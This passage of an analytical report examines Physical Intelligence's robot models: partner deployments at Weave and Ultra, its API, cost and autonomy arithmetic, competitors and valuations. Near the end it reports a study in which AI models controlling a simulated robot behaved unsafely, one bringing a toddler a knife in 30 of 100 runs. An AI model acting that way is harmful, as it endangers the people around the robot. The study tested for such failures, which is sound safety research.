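Even then, outside researchers could not check some of the company's claims. A laboratory with a pair of UR5e arms could count how often π0.7 folds a shirt, but could not confirm that the task was missing from the model's training data. To repeat the company's experiments on varied data, researchers would need the recordings and enough computing power to retrain the model.

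## Robots at work with partner companies

Robots in laundromats and warehouses have to handle whatever customers send, all day, and their failures cost money. Physical Intelligence's most detailed evidence from such places is a February 2026 post in which two partners, Weave and Ultra, describe using its models on customers' laundry and orders. The partners wrote these accounts themselves, but for the website of Physical Intelligence, a supplier they rely on. Both partners also employ people who take control of a robot remotely when the model gets stuck, so the model's value depends on how much of the work those people still do.

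### Folding laundry in San Francisco

Weave tried the models at several locations, including a San Francisco laundromat that RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) identifies as Sea Breeze Cleaners. In Hod's local television report from the same shop, *Clothes-folding robot joins San Francisco laundry business's workforce*, Phillip Sharrette, who works there for the laundry service Tumble, said the robot took about two minutes per item and was still learning. Tumble's chief executive hoped it would eventually let him cut the price of a bag from $55 to $35.

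That would be a big cut to fund from savings on folding. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, $20 pays for an hour of labour, but folding a bag of 40 garments at 30 seconds each would take a person only 20 minutes. The shop also gained business from the robot's novelty, which won't last. The owner said curious passers-by had raised business by 10 to 15%, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Clothes-folding robot joins San Francisco laundry service, boosting business and curiosity* (2025).

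Weave's account for Physical Intelligence compares several versions of the model and reports that π0.6 worked without human control for a significantly larger share of the time than π0.5. RoboHorizon, citing co-founder Sergey Levine, puts π0.6's share at 92%. At that rate, a person would have to control the robot for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day.

Weave also compared two versions of π0.6 that differed only in whether Physical Intelligence had included Weave's recordings in the general training, before fine-tuning. Including them reduced missed grasps (at least two failed attempts in a row) by 42% and interventions by 50% per load of laundry. Weave doesn't say how many loads it counted. If it counted only one or two, the differences could easily be luck.

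If the result is sound, it supports the company's plan to improve its models with customers' data. But it also means a customer benefits most from its recordings by letting Physical Intelligence train the shared model on them, and its competitors may use that model too.

When Weave's robot can't handle a garment, a remote specialist takes over for 5 to 10 seconds, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. At two minutes per item and 92% autonomy, the robot was under human control for nearly ten seconds per garment. It therefore needed either about one 10-second correction per garment or fewer, longer ones. The specialists see through the robot's cameras, which is probably acceptable in a laundromat but may put off people who want a robot at home.

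The scale is still small. New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties* reports that Weave's first model, Isaac 0, folded customers' clothes for more than 2,000 hours in the roughly five months after its February 2026 launch, and was handling over 1,000 pounds of laundry a week. These figures are consistent with each other, though the article questions whether they are. Two thousand hours over 20 weeks is 100 hours a week, enough to fold 3,000 garments at two minutes each. A thousand pounds divided among 3,000 garments is a third of a pound each, about the weight of a T-shirt. Two or three machines could do 100 hours of folding in a normal working week. Weave hasn't said how many of the reported hours ran on Physical Intelligence's models.

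### Packing orders in warehouses

Ultra, a New York company, puts robots at existing packing stations in warehouses that ship online orders. The robots might appeal to warehouses that struggle to keep temporary workers. According to Y Combinator's *Ultra*, one partner told the company that it might hire 20 temporary workers for a day, see 15 arrive in the morning, and find that only five remain after lunch. Ultra uses off-the-shelf hardware and says it can install a robot in hours.

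Packing is hard to automate because the goods vary, the bags are soft, and the robot has to work with other machines at the station. Ultra has used π0, π0.5 and π0.6 at its customers' sites and reports a clear improvement with each. π0.6 succeeded more often than π0.5, and adding Ultra's recordings to the general training raised throughput further. RoboHorizon gives the rate as 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. Ultra's charts include 95% confidence intervals, which makes its results somewhat firmer than Weave's, but the success axis starts at 85% and the throughput axis at 125 items an hour, so the gains look larger than they are.

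Ultra also noticed qualitative improvements. π0.6 was better at following instructions for individual subtasks, which let the robots fit more customers' workflows. It also had more ways to recover when something unusual happened, and it stuck to the one it chose.

Ultra's main result is a continuous video of a robot packing orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. That is much stronger evidence than a clip of a few successful orders. But the video covers only one shift, selected for publication by companies that wanted to show good results, and a buyer would also want to know about the worst shift of the month.

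### How many robots one person can look after

Ultra doesn't define its 96.4%. If it is a share of time, as Weave's figure is, a person controlled the robot for the remaining 3.6% of the shift:

0.036 × 480 minutes ≈ 17 minutes

One remote worker could then look after at most about 28 robots (1 / 0.036), provided that no two ever needed help at once. With that many robots, though, two would often need help at once. If n robots get stuck independently of one another, a robot that needs help will find at least one other in the same state with a probability of

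1 − 0.964^(n − 1)

The table shows how this probability grows and the cost of the worker shrinks as the number of robots increases. The assumptions are a wage of $20 an hour and 165 items per robot per hour.

| Robots per remote worker | Cost of help per robot-hour | Cost of help per item | Chance that another robot also needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | 12.1 cents | 0% |
| 5 | $4.00 | 2.4 cents | 14% |
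| 10 | $2.00 | 1.2 cents | 28% |
| 28 | $0.71 | 0.4 cents | 63% |

The actual chance of a wait would be a little higher, because robots already waiting add to the queue. Going from one robot per worker to ten saves almost 11 cents an item, while going from ten to 28 saves less than one cent more and causes far more waiting. A company like Ultra can therefore make money without perfect autonomy, but it needs enough robots running at the same time to keep a remote worker busy, which is easier with a large fleet than with a few machines at one customer.

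If the 96.4% is instead a share of items, a robot working at 165 items an hour would have needed a person's help with about 48 of the 1,320 it packed in eight hours, or one every ten minutes. A remote team can handle that many interruptions, but they would be a nuisance at a warehouse that wanted its own floor staff to step in.

Ultra feeds the recordings of these interventions back into training. The remote staff therefore produce data as they finish orders, and part of their wages could count as a research expense. This is a working example of the plan to fund data collection through the robots' paid work for customers, although so far those customers pay Ultra, not Physical Intelligence.

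### Folding boxes for chocolates

Physical Intelligence has also run its own trials at outside locations. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the company had placed robots in the back rooms of Dandelion Chocolate in San Francisco to fold cardboard boxes, so that staff could spend more time making chocolate. It had also tried using robots to fold laundry in short-term rental homes.

Tobi Springenberg described assembling the chocolate boxes as too expensive to automate in the classical way. Amin and colleagues had a robot assemble 59 of them in a factory that was probably Dandelion's. The robot had to handle problems that a laboratory test might leave out. For instance, flattened boxes sometimes stuck together, and the robot had to put the extra ones back.

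Speed looks like the main obstacle. The chart of box-assembly throughput ends at 16 boxes an hour, so even the best model took at least 3.75 minutes per box. If a person can fold and label a box in one minute, each box costs 33 cents in labour at $20 an hour. A robot that makes 16 an hour would have to cost less than $5.33 an hour to compete, including maintenance and any human help. Cheap arms that also run at night could meet that limit, but it would leave little money to pay whoever supplies the model. Bloomberg described the trials as part of developing practical uses, when the company wasn't yet selling its technology.

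### The Pi API

Physical Intelligence worked closely with Weave and Ultra, but it can't do that with thousands of customers. On 13 October 2026 it opened a test service, the Pi API, that lets developers do the work themselves. They upload demonstrations, fine-tune the latest models on hosted computers, run them over the network, and use the robot's failures to decide what to record next.

Much of the benefit of the service comes from choosing the right recordings. If one shirt in 20 arrives inside out, a hundred randomly chosen demonstrations will include about five such shirts. A developer who knows that the robot fails on inside-out shirts can record a hundred of them. Li (2026), in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* ("Has embodied AI reached its API moment too?"), points out that developers who are told to collect more data still have to work out which stage of the job goes wrong, whether to start the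 new demonstrations from the failed position, and how to confirm that the next version is better. Li guesses that only about a thousand people in China can make real use of the training tools that go with published robot models. If that is roughly right, a hosted service saves its customers from hiring these scarce specialists, but they still have to diagnose the robot's failures themselves.

In its announcement, Physical Intelligence shows two groups of users. It worked closely with companies in the first group, which includes Weave, Ultra, the kitchen-robot company CloudChef and an unnamed dairy business. The most striking example is Actor, which automates heavy machinery. On a commercial job in Utah, its wheel loader runs with no operator inside, scooping up material and tipping it into a dump truck. A wheel loader has little in common with a pair of light arms folding shirts, so this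 example supports the claim that the models can adapt to very different machines. It doesn't show how much of the skill came from the shared model rather than Actor's own data. Measuring that would require a comparison with a model trained from scratch.

The second group tried the API early to see whether they could make progress on their own. The announcement shows 14 such companies, including Ultra. Almond, which builds a two-armed robot named Axol, wants Axol to make its own parts. After four days of work with the API, Axol was removing the rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly. Four days is impressively short if the robot can now do the job reliably, but Almond, like the other early users, shows its result in a video without giving a success rate, a cycle time or the number of demonstrations. The announcement is therefore good evidence that outsiders can get started quickly,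 but it does little to show that they end up with a robot worth paying for.

Most of these robots, in the United States, Japan and Switzerland, used models running on Physical Intelligence's servers. The company says some early users had problems with network connectivity. The latest models can tolerate a steady delay of up to about a quarter of a second, but a robot whose connection drops for several seconds will run out of commands. This is a nuisance at a wired packing station, where the arm can simply stop, but a heavy loader moving around a remote site with patchy mobile coverage needs a way to stop safely.

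### Prices, customers' data and responsibility for failures

Physical Intelligence has published no prices for the API, and developers must apply for access and explain what they want to build, according to TMTPost's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* ("Has the OpenAI of robotics arrived?"). Sacra, which researches private companies, also notes that the announcement includes no standard price per robot or uniform contract. Physical Intelligence could charge by operating time, as a competing service does, or collect a royalty on each robot sold.

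TMTPost interviewed people in China's robotics industry, who might become customers or competitors. They expected robot makers to pay for tests, mainly to find out how much their hardware could do with a better model. They were less sure that anyone would keep paying once the robots were at work. Jiabin, an entrepreneur who develops robot applications in Singapore, said that businesses would find continuing fees expensive, especially in China, where labour is still fairly cheap. A firm could use the API to identify a worthwhile job and then switch to something cheaper. Physical Intelligence's open models make this easier, since a customer with enough expertise can fine-tune π0.5 without paying the company.

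Sharing data was another worry, because a robot company's recordings, including those of its failures, may be among its most valuable assets. Gashero, an experienced engineer in the field, said that a company whose data ends up in Physical Intelligence's training would be giving away its advantage to a model that also serves its competitors. But in Weave's experiment, including the company's data in the general training halved the interventions, so keeping data private could mean giving up that benefit. Strong companies with a lot of data have the most to lose by sharing it, so the firms most willing to share may have less to offer. The announcement and interviews don't make clear whether Physical Intelligence may train its shared models on what API customers upload. Sacra cautions that opening up models doesn't automatically give a company rights to customers' data.

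Some customers can't send their data to an outside server. According to TMTPost, many factories, government bodies and shops would need the model to run on their own premises or in a private cloud. That would also help with poor connections, but it would make the service more expensive to support and limit what Physical Intelligence could learn from the robots.

Another question in the interviews was who pays when a robot breaks something or ruins an order. If a supplier provides only logs and test results, without promising an outcome or compensation, the customer bears the risk. Chinese customers in particular are used to paying for a finished project that passes an agreed inspection. Physical Intelligence can't easily promise that, because it doesn't control the robot, the demonstrations or the site. A partner such as Ultra can, which is one reason the partners may keep a large share of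 the money.

### Why the partners earn money and the supplier doesn't

Bloomberg's sources said in October 2026 that Physical Intelligence did not yet have revenue, as Dina reported. Ultra was already describing its robots as "revenue-generating" in February. Warehouses pay Ultra to get orders packed, and Ultra supplies the robot, the installation and the remote staff. Physical Intelligence supplies one component, the robot model, and has so far received data and experience in return. If the report is right, the partners have not paid Physical Intelligence anything that it counts as revenue.

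Weave sells its home robot for about $8,000 or rents it out for $449 a month, according to New Atlas. A laundromat that ran one for 176 hours a month at 92% autonomy would need about 14 hours of remote help. At $20 an hour, that would cost Weave about $280, or more than 60% of the rent, before the cost of the robot itself. A household that used it for 30 hours a month would need only about $48 of help. A flat rent therefore suits homes much better than laundromats, though businesses may well pay a different price.

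Robot.com, a delivery-robot company formerly known as Kiwibot, also rents out a wheeled humanoid named R-noid that uses Physical Intelligence's model. The Next Web's *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* reported fewer than 40 units at about a dozen customers in June 2026. In its announcement, *No Legs, All Lift to the Bottom Line* (2026), the company promises a working robot 8 to 12 weeks after the first site visit. Ultra's figure of "hours" covers only the installation, so the two aren't directly comparable, but Robot.com's is probably closer to what a new customer should plan for.

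All of these partners have worked out their costs while the model was, as far as outsiders can tell, free or nearly free. Physical Intelligence has to cover the cost of running the models as well as its research, and once it charges for the model, the partners' profits will fall or their customers will pay more. Assuming an H100 chip costs $3 an hour, reserving one for a single packing robot costs just under two cents per item at Ultra's pace. The version of π0.7 that also generates pictures of the goal needs five chips, or about nine cents per item. Sharing chips among robots would reduce these costs, though the simpler version looks affordable without sharing.

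By a rough estimate, the company is far from the revenue that investors expect. If it charged $1 per hour of robot work, a robot working two shifts a day, 250 days a year, would run for 4,000 hours and bring in $4,000. Ultra said in February that it was moving towards hundreds of installations, and 500 of them would bring in $2 million a year. Reaching $1 billion a year, a reasonable target for a company in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion, would take 250,000 robots. Charging $10 an hour would reduce that to 25,000, but $10 is half the wage assumed for a human worker, and the robot itself still has to be paid for.

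### What a buyer would need to know

A business deciding whether to use such a robot needs the full cost of each correctly finished item:

cost per item = (robot + model fee + remote help, per hour) / correct items per hour

Suppose a packing robot costs $6 an hour, plus $2 for its share of a remote worker who covers ten robots and $1 for the model, or $9 in total. At 165 items an hour, each item costs about 5.5 cents to pack, compared with about 12 cents for a person who works at the same speed for $20 an hour. But if the robot packs only 70 items an hour, its cost rises to about 13 cents an item, more than the person's. These prices are guesses, because Ultra's accounts of its work don't include what its customers pay.

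The published autonomy figures also leave out several things that can change the result:

- **Uptime:** A robot that is switched off for repairs doesn't need any help, so a high autonomy figure can hide a lot of lost hours. If the packing robot in the example is out of action for a quarter of the shift while the hourly bills continue, an item costs 7.3 cents instead of 5.5.
- **Undetected mistakes:** A remote worker can only correct an error that somebody notices. If one item in 200 goes to the wrong customer and each mistake costs $10, that adds five cents per item, about as much as everything else together.
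- **The price of interventions:** The buyer needs to know whether the rent includes unlimited remote help, how quickly somebody responds, and whether help is available on a night shift.
- **Changes in the work:** New packaging or products may require more demonstrations, and the contract should state who records them and how long the robot will be out of use.

*Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) cites research by the AI company Anthropic which found that robots are currently cheaper than people for only 0.3% of working time in the United States. Packing and folding may well be among the exceptions, since the movements repeat and mistakes usually cost little to fix. A buyer could test this by paying the partner per correct item, instead of per robot, for a few months. The partner would then bear the risk of slow or idle machines.

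## How rival companies and methods compare

Investors have valued two rivals, Skild AI and Figure, more highly than Physical Intelligence. Skild AI, like Physical Intelligence, makes software for other firms' robots, and Figure builds its own humanoids. Several younger startups are trying different kinds of model or data. Since September 2026, all of these companies have also faced competition from general-purpose AI models, which can now control a robot directly, though slowly and at high cost.

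### Software for other companies' robots

Skild AI has almost the same plan as Physical Intelligence. Its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, wants "one brain for any robot, any task, any scenario", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Skild AI Raises $1.4 Billion as Investors Chase General-Purpose Robotics*. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026) reported that Skild raised about $1.4 billion in January, at more than three times its valuation seven months earlier. SoftBank led the round. Sequoia Capital and Bezos's investment firm also took part, so some investors have backed both companies.

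The main difference is that Skild AI has paying customers. According to Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, the company's annual revenue run rate passed $100 million ten months after its first commercial deployment, with more than 60 customers. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so the company hadn't yet earned $100 million.

Skild AI's $100 million in run-rate revenue is a lot for the number of robots, which The Next Web's *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* puts in the hundreds. If there are fewer than 1,000, each brings in more than $100,000 a year. A robot working two shifts runs for 4,000 hours a year, and paying a person $20 an hour for that time would cost $80,000. Customers are therefore probably paying for hardware, installation or engineering as well as the model, so Physical Intelligence can't count on earning as much per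 robot from the model alone.

Skild AI's earlier revenue is also hard to interpret. The company earned about $30 million within a few months of 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. But it announced the $100 million in September 2026, which implies that its first commercial deployment was around November 2025. Earning $30 million in the last two months of the year would have meant an annual run rate of $180 million, so some of the money probably came from other work, such as development contracts.

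Skild AI's newest model, S1, learns a job from a single video. An operator records the task and gives the recording to the robot as a prompt, and the model's parameters don't change. Customers of Physical Intelligence's service instead upload demonstrations and fine-tune a model on them. Skild AI argues that this doesn't scale, because factories constantly change their parts and workstations and each change would require a new dataset. But its announcement gives no success rate for S1, and some of the hardest jobs it lists are unfinished. The company is "working towards" using S1 to make wire harnesses and is still piloting robots in commercial kitchens. In its own cooking experiment, the model took a week to cook its first egg, but two more months to do it reliably.

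Generalist AI is a smaller competitor with similar roots. Its founder, Pete Florence, helped create RT-2 at DeepMind, as Dotson (2026) notes in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*. The company released its model GEN-1 in April 2026 and raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation two months later.

Dream Labs, founded by former NVIDIA researchers, came out of secrecy in October 2026 with $90 million and a model called Dream-1. The company says in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) that Dream-1 can control two-armed robots it was never trained on, with no demonstrations and no fine-tuning. Customers can use it through an API from $3 an hour. If it works reliably, customers could skip the recording stage that Physical Intelligence's service requires.

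### Models that predict video

Dream-1 is a world action model, which predicts how the scene will look as well as how the robot should move. A VLA learns which action chunk A suits the camera images o and the instruction ℓ. A world action model also predicts the coming video V. The joint prediction can be split into two parts:

p(V, A | o, ℓ) = p(V | o, ℓ) · p(A | V, o, ℓ)

Ordinary video can help train the first part, predicting what happens next, because that doesn't require a record of motor commands. Only the second part, working out the movement, needs robot data. It is easier because pictures of a gripper closing on a cup nearly determine the movement. A model may calculate both parts together. π0.7 applies the same idea but uses a separate image model to produce the subgoal images in its prompts.

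The founders of Dream Labs reported in February 2026 that an earlier model, DreamZero, could do unfamiliar tasks on a new robot after about 30 minutes of data from that robot. Dream-1 is meant to work without any data from the new robot. It outputs the position of each gripper instead of commands for each joint, so the same output can suit many arms. The robot's own software then has to find a path for the arm. Lü (2026) points out in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* ("Former Nvidia team makes a crack in robotics' chicken-and-egg problem") that this may fail near obstacles or when a joint reaches its limit. Dream-1 also can't control walking or fingered hands.

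Dream Labs reports an average task score of 59%, with each attempt costing about one-sixteenth as much as with Google's general model, Gemini 4 Argon. Its videos show an impressive range of machines, including an 18-year-old research robot, but they are selected clips. If the model doesn't work for a customer, they can send in demonstrations and pay for fine-tuning, much as they would at Physical Intelligence.

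Runway, best known for video generators, is following the same route. Its *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) argues that robot data will always be scarce while video is practically limitless, and promises to publish the model's weights. On the 120 simulated tasks in NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, Praxis-1 is listed at 46.2% and the VLA BiMind v0.5 at 49.2%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Praxis-1 has 27.3 billion parameters against BiMind's 8 billion and needs more than twice the memory. On this test, at least, learning from video hasn't yet justified the larger model. π0.5, the best model Physical Intelligence has published, scored well below both, at about 31%, when Multiverse ran it on the same tasks.

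### Companies that build the robot as well

Figure has the highest valuation of the startups. It raised more than $1 billion at a $39 billion valuation in September 2025, according to Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation*. It makes both humanoids and the model that runs them, Helix, so it can design each for the other and keep all the data.

In September 2026, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test Helix 2.5. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56%, according to ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) ("Figure sends a robot empty-handed into strangers' homes").

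Figure calls the test zero-shot, but only the homes and objects were new. The company had trained the model on all three tasks in other places, according to Tencent Tech's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes and tested its robot's housework in each"). The test was therefore much like Physical Intelligence's test of π0.5, but with ten times as many homes and stricter scoring. Figure's robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, got no credit for partial success, and failed if a person stepped in for safety.

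Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of recordings of people at work. An otherwise identical model that skipped this stage succeeded only 9% of the time. That model started from random numbers, whereas Physical Intelligence's models start from a backbone pretrained on internet data. The experiment therefore shows that recordings of people are far better than no general training, but not whether they are better than an internet backbone. The previous model, Helix 02, is a more relevant comparison because it started from an image-and-text model. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much task data, even though Helix 02 had trained at the test site.

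Index is growing by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock. At that pace, it would gather 10,000 hours, the amount Paxton attributed to π0's robot data, in less than five hours. An hour of human video is less useful to a robot than an hour of teleoperation, and Physical Intelligence had found that recordings of people helped π0.5 only after varied robot training. But Figure has now used such recordings as the foundation of training. Figure's *Project Go-Big* had earlier described a robot that learned to navigate cluttered homes from human video alone.

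Figure has also committed $3.5 billion to computing power for Helix, more than Physical Intelligence has reportedly raised in its entire history.

Figure AI's factory record is more modest. An earlier robot, Figure 02, loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant over 11 months, according to Sacra's *Figure AI*. It ran for about 1,250 hours, loading about 72 parts an hour. That equals only 125 of the ten-hour shifts Sacra describes, enough to cover about half the weekdays in the period.

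Genesis AI tries to make human data easier for a robot to use. More than 100 workers collect data wearing headset cameras and sensor gloves that, the company says, correspond exactly to its robot's hands (Dina, 2026, *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*). The robot, Eno, has two arms on a wheeled base, and the company plans to use it first in factories and warehouses. Designing the hand and glove together removes some of the guesswork in converting human hand movements into robot movements, but the recordings may be less useful for other companies' robots.

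Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Tesla is publicly traded, but its share price reflects the whole company, so it doesn't show what investors think Optimus is worth.

### General AI models at the controls

Large AI laboratories can build models specifically for robots or apply general-use models to them. Google DeepMind builds robot models and announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. OpenAI, which is hiring for robotics, attracted attention with a model it had released for general use.

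Language models began planning robot tasks in 2022, but they left the movements to other software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can specify the exact positions the gripper should move to, look at the result and correct itself. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that it briefly topped the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

The progress has been very fast. In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, found that the best general model they tested completed 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when it steered the arm itself. By November the top system on RoboLab, which NVIDIA classes as an agentic language model, was completing 86.0%. The tasks differ, so the two figures don't measure the size of the improvement. But on RoboLab itself, that system is far ahead of every VLA. (It apparently also receives depth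 images, which BiMind doesn't.)

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a harder test, in which general models controlled the whole body of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

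GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model, including Astra, succeeded in every episode of walking to a goal without disturbing a package. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of the other 60 episodes. Together, the models got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes and no laundry into the washing machine.

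The results suggest that general models do best when the main difficulty is working out what to do and the objects are rigid. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) had similarly found in January that general-purpose agents were sufficient for tasks that mainly require planning. In another simulated test, general models led on following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialised model, Paimon, at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. Xinzhiyuan's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* ("Upset at RoboColiseum: Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 and Gemini 4") describes a model that recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until told to use the handles.

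Physical Intelligence's models get the most practice at laundry, dishes and other jobs that depend on continuous contact, so the company still has something to sell. It probably has less to sell than it expected in 2024, because a robot foundation model was supposed to supply common sense and instruction-following as well as movement, and general models are getting better at the first two.

### The price of thinking before moving

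Speed and cost are the clearest remaining advantages of specialised models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that on one benchmark with real robots, the best general model fully completes a tenth of the hardest tasks. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. That works out to $230 per hour of robot time, compared with a starting price of $3 an hour for Dream-1.

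Playground, which ranks robot models and offers to evaluate them for developers, calculates that if progress since September continues for another year, the top system would complete nine in ten of those tasks. The cost would fall to about $12 per completed task, solely because fewer attempts would fail. That is still far too expensive for ordinary work, since a person paid $20 an hour costs $1 for three minutes. The price per attempt would also have to fall more than tenfold, which is possible given how quickly AI prices have been falling.

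Williams writes that Astra also pauses for seconds to compute its next movement, and that it is much too large to run on a robot. The pauses don't prevent it from using an abacus, but they make it harder to handle a shirt, which keeps falling while the robot waits.

The two kinds of model could also work together, with a general model choosing the steps and a VLA carrying them out. Berman and colleagues found that this combination did worse than the VLA alone on tasks the VLA could already do, because the general model sometimes overrode good movements. The best general models caused little of this loss, and they improved results on tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself. π0.7 responds well to step-by-step coaching from a person, so it should also work well under a general model. Physical Intelligence would then supply a fast component of somebody else's system and would have to share the revenue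 with the general model's supplier.

Customers would also have to test the supervisor's safety on the robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found that Claude models were nearly always safe when answering questions about everyday situations in text, but much less safe when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. One small model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

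### Valuations, revenue and results side by side

| Company | Valuation | Latest revenue figure | Best published result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | $11.5 billion (2026); talks at about $20 billion | None reported (October 2026) | 80% complete success folding shirts on arms with no folding data | Dina; Ai and colleagues |
| Skild AI | Over $14 billion (January 2026) | $100 million run rate (September 2026) | Hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies | Bloomberg; The Next Web |
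| Generalist AI | $2 billion (June 2026) | – | GEN-1 (no comparable rate) | Dotson |
| Dream Labs | – ($90 million seed round) | – | 59% average task score | Dream Labs; Lü |
| Figure | $39 billion (September 2025) | – | 56% complete success in 30 unfamiliar homes | Intel Capital; ifanr |
| Genesis AI | $3.5 billion (November 2026) | – | – | Dina |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | – | 96% success packing car parts | Google DeepMind |

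The percentages are a poor basis for ranking the companies because a score for single items isn't comparable to one for whole rooms. If a robot puts away each object correctly 96% of the time and its failures are independent, it will clear a room of 15 toys without a miss in only 54% of attempts (0.96¹⁵). Scores of 96% for single items and about 56% for whole rooms could therefore come from the same robot.

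The test conditions also differ. Figure tested in homes its robot had never entered, while a production line presents similar parts in similar places all day. Physical Intelligence's 80% comes from shirts that started flat on the table. Dream Labs reports an average score, which may include partial credit. NVIDIA notes that a success rate alone doesn't show why a robot failed. Scores can be ranked when all the models attempt the same tasks under the same rules, as on RoboLab, but none of these companies' headline results was produced that way.

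Revenue is easier to compare, but the dates matter. Dividing Skild AI's valuation by its run rate gives:

$14 billion ÷ $100 million = 140

The multiple of 140 times revenue divides a January valuation by revenue from September. The same valuation was about 470 times the $30 million in revenue from 2025. A new funding round at a higher valuation would raise the 140 figure.

At a valuation of 140 times revenue, Physical Intelligence would need annual sales of about $82 million to support its $11.5 billion valuation, and about $143 million to support one of $20 billion. Earning the larger amount at $1 per robot-hour would take nearly 36,000 robots working two shifts a day. Its investors are paying more for potential than Skild AI's investors are, because growth in its existing sales cannot support the price.

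The wider sector has attracted far more money than either company. The data firm PitchBook reportedly counted $27.6 billion of investment in 2025. Physical Intelligence's $600 million round would be about 2% of that, though the share depends on whether the total includes businesses such as self-driving cars or military drones. Physical Intelligence, Skild AI, Generalist AI, Genesis AI and Dream Labs have together raised about $3.4 billion in 2026, so rivals can evidently raise money to catch up.

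### Whether a lead can last

If robot models become interchangeable, customers will choose the cheapest one that works, and none of the developers will earn much from their models. There are already signs of this. Nine of the ten highest-ranked models in Playground's index came out in the previous three months. Dream Labs had a model on sale after six months of work. π0.5 is free to download, and Runway intends to publish Praxis-1. Jang also expects much the same data to benefit every laboratory, which would make their models more alike.

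Switching suppliers is also fairly easy, since a customer who has recorded demonstrations for one can upload them to another. If S1 can learn a job from one video, that ability attracts customers but can also make them easier to lose, because they can show the same video to a competitor's model once it learns as quickly.

Skild AI argues the opposite, but concedes that a robot that already opens a certain bottle cap reliably learns little from opening it thousands more times. It says the same recordings can still help a general model that is learning many different jobs. So the company plans to deploy the general model, let each copy specialise, and use what the specialists learn to improve the next general version. Customers would then get a better starting point from the supplier with the most varied work.

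A large fleet probably helps most with rare failures. Suppose one item in 20,000 comes in packaging that jams the gripper. Five hundred robots, each packing 165 items an hour, would encounter the problem 100 times in about 24 hours of operation. A rival with five robots would need about 2,400 hours. No benchmark contains many cases that rare, so a supplier could lose the top spot on a leaderboard and still have the most reliable warehouse robots.

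The evidence for this advantage is thin so far. In the most direct test, sharing Weave's data halved the interventions, but this showed that a customer's data helped that same customer. For the data to keep a leader ahead, recordings from Weave's laundry would also have to help robots in a warehouse or a kitchen, and customers would have to let the supplier pool them. The rapid turnover on benchmarks is firmer evidence and suggests that general ability alone won't keep any company ahead for long. A lasting lead seems more plausible in particular lines of work, such as packing, where one supplier has seen far more of the failures.

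Physical Intelligence is in the awkward position of depending on partners for data, whereas Figure records everything its own robots do and Skild AI deals with its customers directly. The robots that run Physical Intelligence's models belong to partners such as Ultra, who know the customers, handle the failures and could switch to another model. In return, it gets more varied data than most rivals could collect themselves, from shirts to wheel loaders, provided its partners keep sharing.
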